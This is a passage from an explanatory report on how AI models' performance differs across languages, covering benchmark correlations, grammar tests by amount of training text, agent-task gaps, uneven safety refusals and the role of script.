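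The correlation of 0.94 with user ratings is weaker evidence than its reported p-value of 0.008 suggests, because the six models are really three (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B), each with and without extended reasoning. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. Six of the 720 possible orders agree at least that well, which gives the p-value. If the two versions of each model always ranked next to each other, only 48 orders would be possible and four of them would agree that well, so the probability of such agreement by chance would be 1 in 12.

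The low correlations are just as uncertain. Even if the six models were independent, a rough 95% interval for INCLUDE's correlation of −0.26 would run from about −0.9 to 0.7. The user ratings also came from seven languages with plenty of training text, such as French, Japanese and Russian, so they can't be used to confirm that LiT predicts what Yoruba speakers would prefer.

The correlations with English tests support a narrower conclusion than the one Skorobogat and colleagues draw. The correlations show that a model with a high average on a multilingual mathematics test is probably good at mathematics, which is a good reason not to treat that average as a measure of language skill. But they compare different models, while a cross-lingual gap compares one model's results in two languages. A test can rank models by mathematical ability and still show that one of them solves fewer problems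 in Swahili than in English.

### Recognising correct grammar

Grammar tests need neither translated questions nor special knowledge. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages that a program made from existing grammatical annotations. The two sentences in a pair differ in one word form, as in "The dogs next door bark" and "The dogs next door barks". A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

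In October 2026, Chen and Jumelet reported results for six families of open-weight models. They tested base models, trained only to predict text, and post-trained models, trained further to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each family.

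| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The relation with the amount of text is very clear, and translation errors can't have caused it. However, the sentences differ between languages, so some of the gap may come from harder agreement rules or annotation errors. The smallest group also includes languages that nobody speaks today, such as Gothic, so its average is a poor guide to what living speakers would experience.

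Post-training lowered accuracy by about three or four points in every group. The loss was 7% of the margin above guessing in the languages with the most text and 18% in those with the least. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because Chen and Jumelet gave the sentences to the post-trained models in a chat format and to the base models as plain text.

Chen and Jumelet also asked the models directly which of the two sentences was correct. The table compares the two methods' results for the post-trained models, averaged over all 101 languages.

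| Post-trained model | Higher probability for the correct sentence | Correct sentence named when asked |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAya (3.35 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76.1% | 82.3% |

They conclude that post-trained models know more grammar than they can state. This holds for the small models, which did little better than guessing when asked. But the difference almost disappears for Qwen 3.5 and reverses for Gemma 4, so it looks more like a weakness of small and older models than a general feature of post-training. In languages with little text, both methods often gave results close to guessing, so they can't show whether a model knew more grammar than it could state.

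Adding a short cue before each sentence, equivalent to "This is a sentence in German", also raised accuracy. Cues written in the same language as the sentence raised the base models' average from 81.9% to 84.0%. English cues raised it to 83.6%, so on average most of the benefit came from naming the language. Chen and Jumelet report that cues in the language itself helped most for languages where text was scarce. One AI model wrote these cues and another checked them, so errors may have made them less helpful in the rarest languages.

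### Following instructions and completing tasks

Tests that require several correct steps tend to show larger gaps than exam questions. On the revised agent tasks in GAIA-v2-LILT, Claude Opus 4.6's Hindi score was still 79% of its English score, whereas the Claude models in Anthropic's June 2026 table reached 92% to 97% of their English scores on exam questions in Hindi. The gap between English and Hindi on the agent tasks was 17 percentage points, with a random error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

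Small differences in comprehension can add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 12 steps right, it completes 89% of the tasks. At 97% per step, it completes only 69%. This assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can often notice and correct errors.

The same may apply to instructions with several conditions. Ojewale and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had a much larger gap between English, French and Spanish in following these instructions than in reading. But that model is small and now old, and the strongest models are no longer weak in these three languages on other tests.

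### Safety behaviour

Models may also refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (May 2025), Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that safety performance, like capability, lagged in many languages outside a small, globally dominant group. The researchers worked at Cohere, which develops multilingual models.

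Developers' reports make it hard to tell how much of this difference remains. In the system cards for GPT-5.2 and the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives scores on harmful requests by category, such as self-harm and hate, but not by language. A model that refuses 95% of such requests overall could refuse a much smaller share of those in a language that makes up 1% of the test.

Measuring the difference also requires a grader that is equally strict in every language. Zhou and colleagues found one reward model to be far more lenient in Ukrainian than in English. A language model graded by it would look much safer in Ukrainian even if its replies were the same in both languages.

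A low score on a safety test can have different causes. A model may understand a dangerous request in Swahili but fail to refuse it because it learned to refuse mainly from English examples. In Fon, it may not understand the request well enough to refuse it or to give useful help. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish these failures, although only the first gives the user dangerous information.

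### Training text, script and task

The amount of text in a language predicts gaps better than anything else in these studies. In the reading test, languages with more digital resources had smaller losses (a rank correlation of −0.59 over 16 languages). Languages that need more tokens for the same text also tended to have larger losses, but the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.10 after controlling for resources. With so few languages, this analysis could easily miss a moderate effect of token count.

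Script seems to matter little for reading and exam questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same relative score in Arabic, Chinese and Korean as in French, and its lowest score is in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. In the reading test, non-Latin script had zero correlation with the size of the loss. Script may matter more for recalling facts, because Goldman and colleagues found that facts transferred better between languages with the same script.

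The ranking of languages also depends on the task. Swahili has the second-lowest score in most of these exam results, but models scored slightly higher on comprehension of the Swahili articles than of the Portuguese ones. Perhaps the Swahili translations stay closer to the English wording, which would make the expected answers easier to match. Religious texts may also make up a larger share of the Swahili in the models' training data.

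For the strongest models, the gaps have nearly closed on school-level problems and exam questions in widely used languages. By late 2025, these models scored almost equally in eleven languages on the corrected MGSM and averaged over 95% across 43 languages on PISA items. Fable 5.2's results now show the same for exam questions in Swahili and come very close in Yoruba. Smaller models still lag in both languages, which affects people who choose them for their lower price.

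Unchecked translations weaken the evidence for a gap more than the evidence against one. If a model scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English on a test with some faulty Yoruba questions, its real gap is probably no larger, unless the translations gave away the answers or the model had memorised the answers. If it scores much lower in Yoruba, the faulty questions may be the cause. This uncertainty applies to GPT-5.2's 10-point gap between Spanish and Yoruba, even though professionals translated the questions. It applies more strongly to agent tests that use machine translation. The grammar results and round-trip scores don't depend on translated questions, and both show large gaps in low-resource languages, at least for open-weight models.

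The tables from Anthropic and OpenAI cover the same 14 languages besides English. They omit Fon, Aymara and Quechua, which had the largest losses in the reading test, so even perfect scores would not show whether a model can read those languages.
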